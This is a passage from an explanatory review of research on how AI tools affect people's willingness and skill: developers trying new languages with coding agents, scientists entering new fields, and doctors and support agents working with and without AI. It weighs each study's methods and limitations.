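People also adopt agents for reasons unrelated to a new project. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) used Microsoft's logs to study tens of thousands of its engineers. They found that first use of Copilot CLI, an agent from GitHub, spread mainly through colleagues. An engineer's odds of trying it were 216 percent higher if more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager had recently used it than if none had. People who copy a colleague are less likely to be starting a new language at the same time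 than people who adopt an agent for a new project, although colleagues may also start a project together.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues warn that public traces miss many users, because someone may hide the co-author line or use the agent only on private code. Some of Quispe and Xu's later adopters may therefore have been using an agent already, which would make the true effect larger than the estimate. The Microsoft logs avoid this problem, and adopters there completed about 24 percent more pull requests (proposed changes that a project accepts) than they otherwise would have. The study did not report whether those changes were in unfamiliar languages.

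Both research teams have ties to Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Murphy-Hill and colleagues work for Microsoft, Xu works for GitHub, and Quispe was a research associate at Microsoft–GitHub while working on the paper with Xu. GitHub sells Copilot, which competes with Claude Code, so the researchers had no obvious reason to favor Claude, but Microsoft benefits if people believe that agents expand what programmers can do.

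### Narrow specialists

Quispe and Xu also tested their prediction that specialists would expand the most. They split developers in half by how much they had coded before adoption, then split each half into specialists and generalists by how many languages they had used. The table shows the rise in new languages in the adoption month.

| Coding before adoption | Narrow specialists | Generalists |
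|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Below the median | 2.39 | 1.02 |

Specialists started using two to three times as many new languages as generalists who had coded about as much. A general burst of activity could produce this pattern, although Quispe and Xu argue that it would be unlikely to. Suppose two developers both have a busy month and do the same work, building a website with JavaScript, Python and a shell script. If one has used only Python before, she records two new languages, while someone who has already used all three records none. The total number of languages in use did rise by a similar amount for specialists and generalists, about 2.2 among the more active developers and 2.9 among the less active ones.

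The result is still some evidence of willingness, because specialists used the agent outside their usual language as well as in it. But it does not show that specialists gain more from an agent than generalists do.

Quispe and Xu also expected more able developers to expand more. Instead, the less active developers started more new languages, which contradicts the prediction if the amount of earlier coding indicates ability. Quispe and Xu consider this a poor test, and they are probably right, because the less active specialists had averaged only 0.07 languages a month before adoption and almost anything they did afterwards would look new. Some may also have been experts who did their work in private.

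### Experienced developers and new libraries

Programmers can also move into unfamiliar work without changing programming language. Python, for example, has different libraries for numerical calculations, charts and websites, so someone who combines libraries in a new way is often building a new kind of program. Daniotti et al. (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, looked for such combinations in more than 30 million commits that 160,097 developers in six countries made between 2019 and 2024. Their estimates of AI's effects come from the 100,097 developers in the United States.

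The researchers identified AI use from the code itself. They collected Python functions (short blocks of code that each do one job) that people had written, mostly in 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. One language model described each function in English, and another wrote a new function from the description. The researchers used these pairs of functions, which did the same job, to train a classifier to tell human code from AI code. Given one human function and one AI function, the classifier would rate the AI function as more likely to be AI-written about 96 percent of the time.

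It still makes mistakes, so the researchers had to correct for them. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) give the formula in an earlier version of the paper:

share written by AI = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate).

For example, if the classifier detects 90 percent of AI-written functions, wrongly flags 10 percent of human-written ones and flags 30 percent of someone's functions overall, the corrected AI-written share is (0.30 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 25 percent. The estimate for the United States was 29 percent by the end of 2024.

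Daniotti et al. then compared each American developer's work across quarters, adjusting for changes that affected everyone. They estimate that a developer whose AI use rose from zero to 29 percent would make 3.6 percent more commits and try 2.7 percent more new combinations of libraries. The result changed little when they counted only common libraries or grouped libraries into 124 broad categories, so AI suggestions of obscure packages probably do not explain it.

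The increase is small, partly because the researchers estimated a person's AI use at any time from only about eight functions, and random errors of this kind tend to make an effect look smaller. Selection could make the increase look larger, as it could in Quispe and Xu's study, because a developer may rely more on AI in the same quarter that she begins unfamiliar work. Daniotti and colleagues say in the earlier version that their design is not ideal for establishing causes. Public research funds in Austria and Hungary paid for the work, and the researchers declare no competing interests.

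Only experienced developers clearly benefited. Their commits rose by an estimated 6.2 percent, and they also accounted for the increase in new combinations. Newcomers used AI for 37 percent of their code, compared with 27 percent among the most experienced, but showed no statistically significant gain. An effect can be too uncertain to detect without being close to zero, so Daniotti's statement in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* that "beginners hardly benefit at all" is a little too strong. Daniotti et al. plausibly suggest that experienced developers benefit more because they are quicker to understand AI's code and spot its mistakes.

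Daniotti and colleagues found that experienced people expanded most, while Quispe and Xu found that specialists did. These findings are compatible because the first study measured experience as years since someone's first activity on GitHub, and the second defined specialists by how few languages they had used. A person can be both, like our programmer, who has ten years in Python and little else, or neither, like a student who has tried six languages in her first year. Someone like our programmer may be the best candidate for expanding with AI, with many languages still to try and enough general skill to check what the agent does. Neither study sorted people by both characteristics, so this is a guess.

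The tools differed too. Daniotti et al.'s data end in December 2024, two months before Anthropic released Claude Code. At that time, most people used chatbots and autocomplete, and had to combine the resulting code into a working program themselves. Newcomers might do better with an agent that does this for them.

### When Italy blocked ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users there until 28 April. Developers did not choose when they lost access, so the ban avoids much of the selection problem. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compares Italian developers with similar ones in France and Portugal, using records of 88,022 GitHub users from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it.

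During the ban, the number of new programming languages that Italians used in their projects fell by 8.4 percent relative to the other two countries. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 17 percent to a rise of 1 percent, so the evidence for a real fall is suggestive but weak. The researchers adjusted for public holidays, but anything else that happened only in Italy that April could have affected many Italian developers at once and changed the result. The interval doesn't account for this because it was calculated as if developers were independent.

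Some Italians probably got around the ban, which would make ChatGPT's effect look smaller. Bonabi and colleagues found similar results in the first week, when fewer people would have found a workaround. They also say that no other general-purpose chatbot was available at the time, but Quispe and Xu date the launch of Microsoft's Bing Chat to February 2023.

The number of new languages is better evidence of willingness than of skill, though Bonabi and colleagues call it "skill acquisition". The fall in that number suggests that some people who would have tried a new language with ChatGPT's help did not try one without it.

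Both the empowerment and dependence hypotheses allow for that. To tell them apart, we would need to know whether Italians still tried more new languages than they had before ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so a comparison with the previous autumn might have helped, but Bonabi and colleagues' main comparison starts in February 2023.

Once ChatGPT returned, Italians used new languages at about the same rate as before the ban. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out the temporary surge that would follow if they had only postponed their plans. The number of new projects rose to 9.9 percent above its level before the ban. Some people may have waited for ChatGPT before starting, much as METR's developers held tasks back.

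The fall in new languages was clearest among developers who had been on GitHub for a moderate length of time, at 15 percent. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that these developers know enough to learn from ChatGPT but still have much to learn. The longest-standing users showed an estimated fall of 11 percent, but the margin of error is so wide that the true figure could be zero or twice as large. The difference between the middle group and newcomers, who showed no fall, is a little better supported.

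Within the middle group, the use of new systems languages, such as C and Rust, fell by half, and the use of new specialised languages, such as those for iPhone apps, fell by about 64 percent. There was no clear change for general-purpose languages such as Java. These percentages come from small numbers, and in the full sample only the fall in specialised languages was clear. Still, they suggest that people most wanted help with languages that are hard to learn from ordinary guides.

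If the fall is real, it counts against Quispe and Xu's assumption that chatbots do not help people take up unfamiliar languages. In 2023 ChatGPT could not edit a project or run the code, but it could explain an error or translate Python into Rust, and apparently this was enough to get some people started.

Newcomers' output of code and new projects fell by 15 percent during the ban and had not fully recovered four weeks later. However, Bonabi and colleagues describe a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) that compared the four days before the ban with its first four days and found that less experienced developers did more and better work without ChatGPT. Those first days may be unusual, since people can finish work they have already begun, but the disagreement is a good reason to be cautious about both results.

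### People who do not program for a living

GitHub's records mostly cover people who already write code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers evidence on others, drawn from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model classified each session by what the person was trying to do, their occupation and whether they succeeded. It could infer an occupation in about 70 percent of sessions. A lawyer who built a script to find missing clauses in contracts counted as a lawyer, even though the session was mostly programming.

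A session counted as a "verified" success if the person achieved their aim and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests, saved work or the user's own confirmation. In sessions that changed code, people in software occupations had verified success 34 percent of the time and people in other occupations 29 percent. The two groups had at least partial success 89 and 88 percent of the time, respectively. Managers had a slightly higher rate of verified success than software engineers, though this may be because they are more likely to tell Claude when they are satisfied.

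This is encouraging for people who want to program without training, but they may have been attempting easier tasks, since a lawyer's script for sorting contracts and an engineer's change to a payment system both count as coding. The sessions also come from people who chose to use a coding agent, and lawyers who do that are probably more technical than most lawyers. At BCG, where everyone had the same coding task, very few consultants reached the right answer even with ChatGPT.

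Anthropic could not see whether anyone used the code afterwards. A non-programmer may confirm that a program works because it worked once, without noticing that it mishandles unusual cases. Professional programmers make that mistake too, but they know more about what to test. The two groups' code may therefore differ in quality even though their success rates were nearly equal.

Expertise in the particular task mattered more than occupation. The language model rated this expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the person gave instructions, what they asked Claude to check and who corrected whom. The figures below compare people doing similar kinds of work of similar estimated value.

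| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Giving up after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the problem seems to be nearly as useful as deep expertise. But the ratings and the outcomes come from the same conversations. If a session goes badly, Claude may have to correct the user more often, and the user then looks less expert. This could make expertise seem more important than it is. (Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and a finding that people in every occupation can use it is good for business.)

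The ratings separate knowing the problem from knowing the programming language. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert because she knows exactly which rules a script must enforce and notices when it gets a case wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about Rust counts as a beginner. Our programmer could be rated either way. If she specifies how fast her tool must run and which inputs it must handle, she resembles the accountant, even though she cannot read much of the code. If she asks the agent what to build, her ten years of Python may help her less.

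An agent may therefore help someone more with a familiar problem in an unfamiliar language than with an unfamiliar problem. People working on an unfamiliar problem find it harder to say what they want and to recognise a wrong answer. They also seem to persist less, since novices who ran into trouble were about three times as likely as others to end the session without success or any code. Those novices may not have given up on the problem, though, as they could have started a new session or asked a colleague for help.

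## Records of scientists entering new fields

Scientists' publication lists show what they choose to work on. In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) traced the histories of 775,323 scientists, most of them in medicine and biology. The share who published in at least one field new to them rose from 30.4 percent in 2022 to 35.5 percent in 2025. If the trend from 2011 to 2022 had continued, the 2025 share would have been about 28.8 percent, so the actual share was 23.2 percent higher.

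There were only 26 fields, so entering a new one can be a big step. A heart specialist who turns to kidney disease stays within medicine, but may enter engineering by publishing on the design of heart valves. However, a paper counts for all of its authors, so a doctor who only supplies patient data to an engineering project is also counted as entering engineering.

The scientists also published about 16 percent more papers in 2023–2025 than in the previous three years, partly because Zheng and colleagues included only people with at least three recent papers in a biomedical archive. Scientists who publish more have more chances to enter a new field. If each paper has a 10 percent chance of being in a new field, someone who writes three has a 27 percent chance of entering one, and someone who writes four has a 34 percent chance. The researchers still found an increase when they compared scientists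 with their own earlier records and adjusted for the number of papers.

### How far they moved

Zheng and colleagues also measured a form of knowledge distance, which they call pivot size. They compared the fields that each paper cites with the fields its author had cited over the previous three years:

pivot = 1 − (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Here a lists the number of references to each field in the new paper, and b does the same for the earlier papers. The result is 0 if the two mixes of fields are identical and 1 if they have no field in common.

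More scientists were entering new fields, but the average paper hardly moved any further from its author's recent work. The average pivot rose from 0.226 in 2022 to 0.242 in 2025. If a scientist who has cited only medicine writes a paper that cites medicine and engineering, a pivot of 0.226 means that 45 percent of the references are to engineering, and 0.242 means 46 percent.

The shift was largest among established scientists, whose average pivot rose from 0.223 to 0.256. Junior scientists' average stayed about the same. Zheng and colleagues suggest that established scientists have the expertise, contacts and freedom to change direction, while junior ones need to become known for something. Experienced developers had a similar advantage in Daniotti et al.'s coding records.

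However, younger scientists' papers showed more signs of AI writing. If AI were the main reason for the change, younger scientists should have moved at least as far, unless it takes experience to use AI this way. Hiring could also explain the change. Senior scientists often lead research groups and put their names on the group's papers, so a professor of medicine who hires an engineer may appear to move towards engineering.

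The pivot rose most, from 0.270 to 0.315, among scientists in low- and middle-income countries where English is not widely used, and Chinese scientists probably account for most of that rise. It was fairly flat in English-speaking countries. AI that helps people read and write English could produce this pattern, but so could changes in what Chinese funders support.

### Inferring AI use from writing style

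Zheng and colleagues could not see who had used AI, so they estimated AI use from the words in each paper, because language models overuse certain words. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* that "underscore" and "establish" were among the words that became much more common in papers after 2022.

For each sentence, the method calculates the probability of its combination of words in human writing, P, and in AI writing, Q. It then finds the share of AI sentences, α, that best fits the whole paper, by maximising the sum over all sentences of

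log[(1 − α)P + αQ].

For example, if "underscore" appears in 1 in 1,000 human sentences and 1 in 100 AI sentences, finding it once proves little, but many such clues across a paper's hundreds of sentences can add up to a useful estimate. In earlier tests, the error was below 3.5 percent. The average estimated AI-written share of a paper rose from 5 percent in 2021 to 19 percent in 2025. The 2021 figure is mostly background error, since ChatGPT did not yet exist.

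A scientist who uses AI to polish her English may not use it to explore a new field. Zheng and colleagues cite a survey of 816 scientists in which those who used AI for writing were much more likely to use it for other research tasks, such as finding information and framing ideas. The method still misses scientists who use AI for research but not for writing, and it does not show which co-author used AI.

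### Selection plus reinforcement

Zheng and colleagues compared 244,062 scientists whose recent papers showed strong signs of AI writing with 211,911 whose papers showed almost none. They matched the groups on field, career stage, type of country and number of recent papers. The AI-writing group was already entering more new fields before 2023, and the gap then widened.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that 34 percent of the AI-writing group and 28 percent of the other group entered a new field each year before 2023, and that 42 and 31 percent did so afterwards. The gap grew from 6 points to 11. The original 6 points predate ChatGPT, so they must be due to selection, but the other 5 might be an effect of AI. Zheng and colleagues call this "selection-plus-reinforcement", meaning that exploratory people took up AI and it may then have made them more exploratory. They stress that their data cannot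 prove that AI had this effect.

Another study gives a reason to doubt even the widening. Yan and Ni (2026), in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, applied the same kind of estimate to about two million papers. (Ni worked on both studies.) They found that the more an author's writing in a field resembled AI text, the wider the range of fields it cited. But this link was strongest in 2021, before ChatGPT, and had fallen by almost two-thirds by 2024. Chatbots can hardly explain the 2021 link, so papers that cross fields may use more of the words that the method associates with AI.

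Zheng and colleagues' method could distort the comparison between the two groups. They took their word frequencies from biology papers, and engineering papers may look more like AI writing by that standard. They also sorted scientists into groups by their papers from 2023 to 2025. A biologist who moved into engineering in those years might therefore be placed in the AI-writing group because she had moved, which would widen the gap between the groups even if AI had no effect. Sorting scientists by papers within their original fields would help rule this out.

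### Entering a field with or without colleagues

Scientists have long entered unfamiliar fields by working with people who know those fields. After 2022, the share of collaborators from outside a scientist's main field rose from 40.9 to 43.7 percent. But in the AI-writing group, the range of a scientist's work depended less on the range of their collaborators' fields, and this link weakened further after 2022. Zheng and colleagues think AI may be replacing some of the help that collaborators used to give.

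*LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) examines the division of labour in 117,211 *PLOS ONE* papers, which state what each author did. After ChatGPT's release, fewer people shared each task and each person did a narrower range of tasks, mainly in teams whose members had never worked together. This suggests that a scientist can work in more fields while doing fewer kinds of work in each, although the records do not show who enters new fields.

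Roles could become narrower even if AI lets people do more. For example, if one biologist can now write all the code for a project with AI, two colleagues who used to help would no longer list coding among their tasks. They would lose some practice, even though she has become more capable with AI. The statements cannot confirm this, because they do not record whether anyone used AI.

### Papers that use AI methods

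Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, reached a less hopeful conclusion about science as a whole. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. They used a language model to classify papers as AI research if the title and abstract indicated that the work used an AI method, and 310,957 papers (0.75 percent) met this test. The methods included principal component analysis, a statistical technique older than electronic computers, and neural networks that analyse images. Using ChatGPT to read about a new field would not normally count.

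Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI methods published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. Most of this advantage seems to come from selection. When they compared scientists with similar records in their first three years, some of whom took up AI in the third year, the AI users had 24 percent more citations and 10 percent more papers than the others by the tenth year.

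To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a point in a space where similar papers lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same discipline and measured how far the most distant paper in each batch lay from the batch's centre:

knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖,

where pᵢ is the position of a paper and c is the average position. After 1,000 such draws, the median extent was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers. More than 70 percent of some 200 subfields showed a difference in the same direction.

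Hao and colleagues describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study. But they compared two sets of papers, not science before and after AI. Any papers that share a method are likely to have similar abstracts, so a comparison with papers that share another method, such as gene sequencing, would help show whether the effect is specific to AI. AI papers are also such a small share of the total that they could narrow science only if scientists dropped other topics to write them, which the measurement does not test.

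AI methods need data, which may explain why scientists used them more on topics where papers often mention data. Hao and colleagues found that the correlation between AI use and mentions of data rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.36 in 2015–2022 and 0.43 since then. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another. The researchers think AI draws many people to the same popular problems, where they work without building on each other's results.

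### Broader scientists, narrower science

Individual scientists can broaden their work while their field narrows. Suppose four scientists each study a different disease. AI then makes it easy to study the two with the most data, and all four scientists switch to studying both. Each scientist now studies two diseases instead of one, but the group covers only two of the original four. If each had kept their own disease and added a colleague's, they would have broadened just as much and the group would still cover all four.

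The rise in scientists entering new fields is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the range of science has widened or narrowed. This distinction also matters for what people gain from AI, because a scientist who joins a crowded topic may be doing work that is new to her but adds little that others would not have found.

### Where the studies conflict

Zheng and colleagues also measured collective breadth and found that it grew, so this example does not reconcile the two main studies. After 2022, papers in the major fields were spread more evenly across the study's 3,731 topics. Scientists who left their main field also moved into a wider variety of other fields.

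Bekkerman and colleagues found little change in how varied papers are. They compared the technical terms in random pairs of papers from a collection of 2.5 million. Papers in physics and mathematics were as varied in 2025 as in 2015. Computer science papers became more alike, but this began long before 2022. Biomedical papers seemed to become more alike after 2022, mostly because journals had added standard statements, such as those on licensing and each author's contribution.

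*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) supports part of Hao and colleagues' result. Among 227 million works, those that used AI as a research method were concentrated in fewer topics than other works.

| Study | What counts as AI use | Period | Range of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | AI method in the title or abstract | 1980–2025 | Narrower in AI papers than in others |
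| Castro-Torres and colleagues | AI method in the abstract | 1960–2024 | Narrower in AI papers than in others |
| Zheng and colleagues | AI-like writing, but not used for the topic result | 2011–2025 | Wider after 2022 |
| Bekkerman and colleagues | None, only the date | 2015–2025 | Little change that began after 2022 |

The difference in periods does not fully explain the conflict, because Hao and colleagues, whose data mostly predate chatbots, found the same pattern, with less certainty, in 4.8 million papers published since 2023. The kind of AI is a better explanation. Papers that use AI methods could cluster around large datasets while the other 99 percent of papers spread out, perhaps because chatbots help people read unfamiliar work. In that case, both sets of measurements would be right, but AI would not have narrowed science as a whole.

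It is less clear that chatbots caused the spread. The topic results from Zheng and colleagues and from Bekkerman and colleagues don't separate AI users from others, and research habits also changed after the pandemic. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) argues that AI methods can widen the search for ideas, but that chatbots make it easier to repeat familiar ways of framing a problem.

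AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that a specialised tool can widen the range of research. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that after AlphaFold's release, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins with known structures. AlphaFold supplied information where there had been none, whereas other AI methods draw scientists to topics that already have data. The tool seems to have changed which proteins scientists are willing to study, but early-stage drug development has not yet followed.

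## Trained professionals working without AI after a period with it

The main evidence on whether AI causes deskilling comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel and customer-support agents who answer technical questions. After a few months of using AI, doctors in Poland found fewer growths without it than they had before. But the support agents seem to have kept part of their improvement when the AI stopped working.

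### Colonoscopies in Poland

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist (a doctor trained in the procedure) examines the large bowel with a flexible camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen while the doctor worked. It compares 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and they had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

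The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the whole drop, the doctors missed an adenoma they would previously have found in about one patient in 17. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 6 per 100 colonoscopies, but these are rare enough that the true number could have risen or fallen by half.

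### Other possible reasons for the drop

This was a before-and-after observational study, so anything else that changed between the autumn and the winter could have caused the drop.

After the centres in Budzyń and colleagues' study installed the AI, it switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors could not save it for certain patients and leave an unusual group to be examined without it. This makes AI days comparable with non-AI days after installation, but it does not make the period after installation comparable with the period before.

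The patients in the two periods differed in sex and age. The share of men rose from 38 to 45 percent, and Budzyń and colleagues point out that this should have raised the detection rate, because men have more adenomas. But the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. Doctors found adenomas in 36 percent of patients aged 60 or over and 15 percent of younger ones, so even a drop of 10 percentage points in the share of older patients would have lowered the detection rate by only about 2 points. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower in the second period.

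The researchers could not adjust for everything. For 37 percent of patients, they did not know the reason for the colonoscopy. Poland also suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have been at lower risk than others of the same age and sex.

The suspension also raises the question of workload. The researchers counted 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, up from 795 in the first. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that the increase could have affected their results. But their count excludes screening colonoscopies, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. The researchers had no records of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which would help settle this.

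Much of the drop came from the five female doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which could be chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall drop would have been about 2 points instead of 6. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that rates may have fallen furthest at the centres where they were highest initially because unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why rates fell more at some centres than others, but it explains the average drop less well, since nobody chose the centres for their high rates.

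Doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than without it in the first period, even though AI raised detection by an average of 8 percentage points in 20 randomized trials. One possible explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas. Another, which Budzyń and colleagues suggest, is that such trials exaggerate AI's benefit because doctors in the comparison groups have become worse at working without it.

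Doctors' dependence on AI seems unlikely to explain all of its benefit over unaided work. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals and clinics. AI raised detection at the 42 facilities that had it compared with 97 control facilities, where doctors would have had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

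### Skill or attention

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, distinguishes the immediate cost of removing a tool from the effect of having used it earlier. In Poland, the immediate cost was the gap between AI days and non-AI days in the second period:

25.3% − 22.4% = 2.9 percentage points.

This gap is small enough to be chance. Even a real gap would not be evidence of deskilling, because a useful tool also helps people who have lost no skill. The evidence of deskilling is the 6-point difference between the two periods, though Trattner notes that other changes over time could also explain it.

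Even if AI caused that difference, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills would hardly change within a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. But if their skills are that stable, AI is also less likely to have eroded them so quickly, especially as the doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without it. They may instead have become less attentive, which would be closer to learned dependence than to forgetting what an adenoma looks like. In an earlier eye-tracking experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors moved their eyes less when AI was also looking for growths. A doctor used to waiting for AI to mark the screen may search less carefully without it.

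Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, interpret the result more favourably, arguing that when AI reliably takes over detection, doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They recommend regular practice with AI switched off. But the Polish doctors already had many days without AI, and they found fewer adenomas on those days. If the drop was real, unaided practice alone did not prevent it.

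In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to find out whether the effect is genuine.

### Later studies in Norway and Japan

The closest thing to a replication is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 millimetres or more.

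| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group clearly gained or lost anything afterwards. For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so a moderate loss is possible. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice in the last phase than in the first, which could have hidden a loss caused by AI.

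Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Another possible reason for the different results is that the Norwegian study did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. If doctors who are used to AI mainly miss very small growths, the study would not have detected it. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies and has received fees from Olympus, which makes the AI that the Polish centres used.)

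In a Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed a hospital where half of the examination rooms had AI, so doctors worked both with and without it. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part over three years. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the others showed no clear change. These results cast doubt on the idea that doctors do worse without AI only while they are still using it at other times.

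This study was not randomized either. The researchers matched patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) note that doctors found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate without AI, and suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers say that unmeasured differences between the patients are a likelier explanation. If so, those differences could also have affected their finding that doctors did not get worse. Three years of ordinary practice might also have made up for some loss of skill.

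Together, these studies suggest that a large, lasting loss of skill is unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller loss or a lapse of attention while people are still using AI.

### Customer support during outages

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. Between late 2020 and early 2021, many of them got an AI assistant that suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Its developers had trained it on past chats, marking which agents were top performers, so that it would suggest replies like theirs. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. With AI, they solved about 15 percent more problems per hour.

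Sometimes the AI failed for a few minutes or hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer's test crashed the system, and almost every chat went without suggestions. Such outages can show whether agents learned from the AI, because agents do not choose when they happen and have to keep working. During an outage, agents should have stayed faster than they were before the AI if they had learned from it, and gone back to their old speed if they had only been copying it.

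Agents also get faster with experience. Those who never had AI went from solving about 1.8 problems an hour to about 2.5 over their first eight to ten months. In their main analysis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compare agents who had AI with those who did not, and adjust for how long each had been in the job.

When the AI was working, chats became 10 to 15 percent shorter soon after agents got it. During outages, agents who had used it for three months were faster than before they had it, but those who had used it for only a month were hardly faster. The agents who had followed the AI's suggestions most closely in their first month improved quickly and stayed faster during outages. Those who had often ignored the suggestions showed no improvement during outages, even after months of access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that agents learn by trying a suggestion and seeing how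 the customer responds.

This is encouraging, but the estimates are imprecise. By these estimates, chats during outages were 15 to 25 percent shorter than before AI, a bigger improvement than when the AI was working. Agents are unlikely to have done better without help, so the chats during outages were probably different, perhaps because customers had easier problems. Some agents may also still have received suggestions, since an outage did not always affect everyone. And the researchers could measure only how long each of these chats lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem.

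The results may also reflect selection, since agents decided how closely to follow the AI and those who followed it may have been quicker learners. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that former users "continued to outperform those who had never used the system", which sounds more certain than these results justify.

### Why the agents may have kept more

The two studies differ in several ways that could affect what people retain.

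| | Polish doctors | Customer-support agents |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI did | Marked suspected growths | Suggested replies and documents |
| Experience beforehand | 28 years on average | From under a month to over a year in the job |
| Time with AI | Up to about three months | Gains during outages appeared by about three months |
| Work without AI | Whole days, set by the date | Outages of minutes or hours |
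| Measure | Finding at least one adenoma | Length of the chat |

The most plausible explanation is the type of help the AI gives. A mark on the screen shows a doctor where to look this time, but the doctor doesn't learn a better way of searching from it. An agent can reuse a suggested reply with the next customer, and after seeing the AI suggest a useful question many times, can ask it from memory. People in the professional writing experiment may have learned in the same way, by imitating good AI drafts.

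Prior skill probably matters too. The doctors had little to learn about recognising growths, while many of the agents were new. The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36 percent more problems per hour with AI, but the most skilled fifth did not improve. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomized experiment in Alibaba's customer service, customer ratings rose for agents who started with the lowest ratings and fell for those who started with the highest.

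But these results come from agents who had AI available. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided the outage results by how closely agents had followed the AI, not by skill. If the best agents became slower during outages while newer ones stayed fast, their study would fit the Polish result much better. Among trainee doctors, at least, using AI need not cause harm. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, although the study included only six people.

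The length of time with AI is a weaker explanation, because the doctors' decline and the agents' improvement both appeared within about three months. Neither study shows what happens to people who use AI for several years and then have to work without it.

### Familiar work and willingness

The doctors and agents did not choose to take on anything new. The doctors performed a procedure they had each done more than 2,000 times, and the company assigned chats to whichever agent was free. The results are therefore evidence about dependence, but not much evidence about whether AI makes people more willing to explore.

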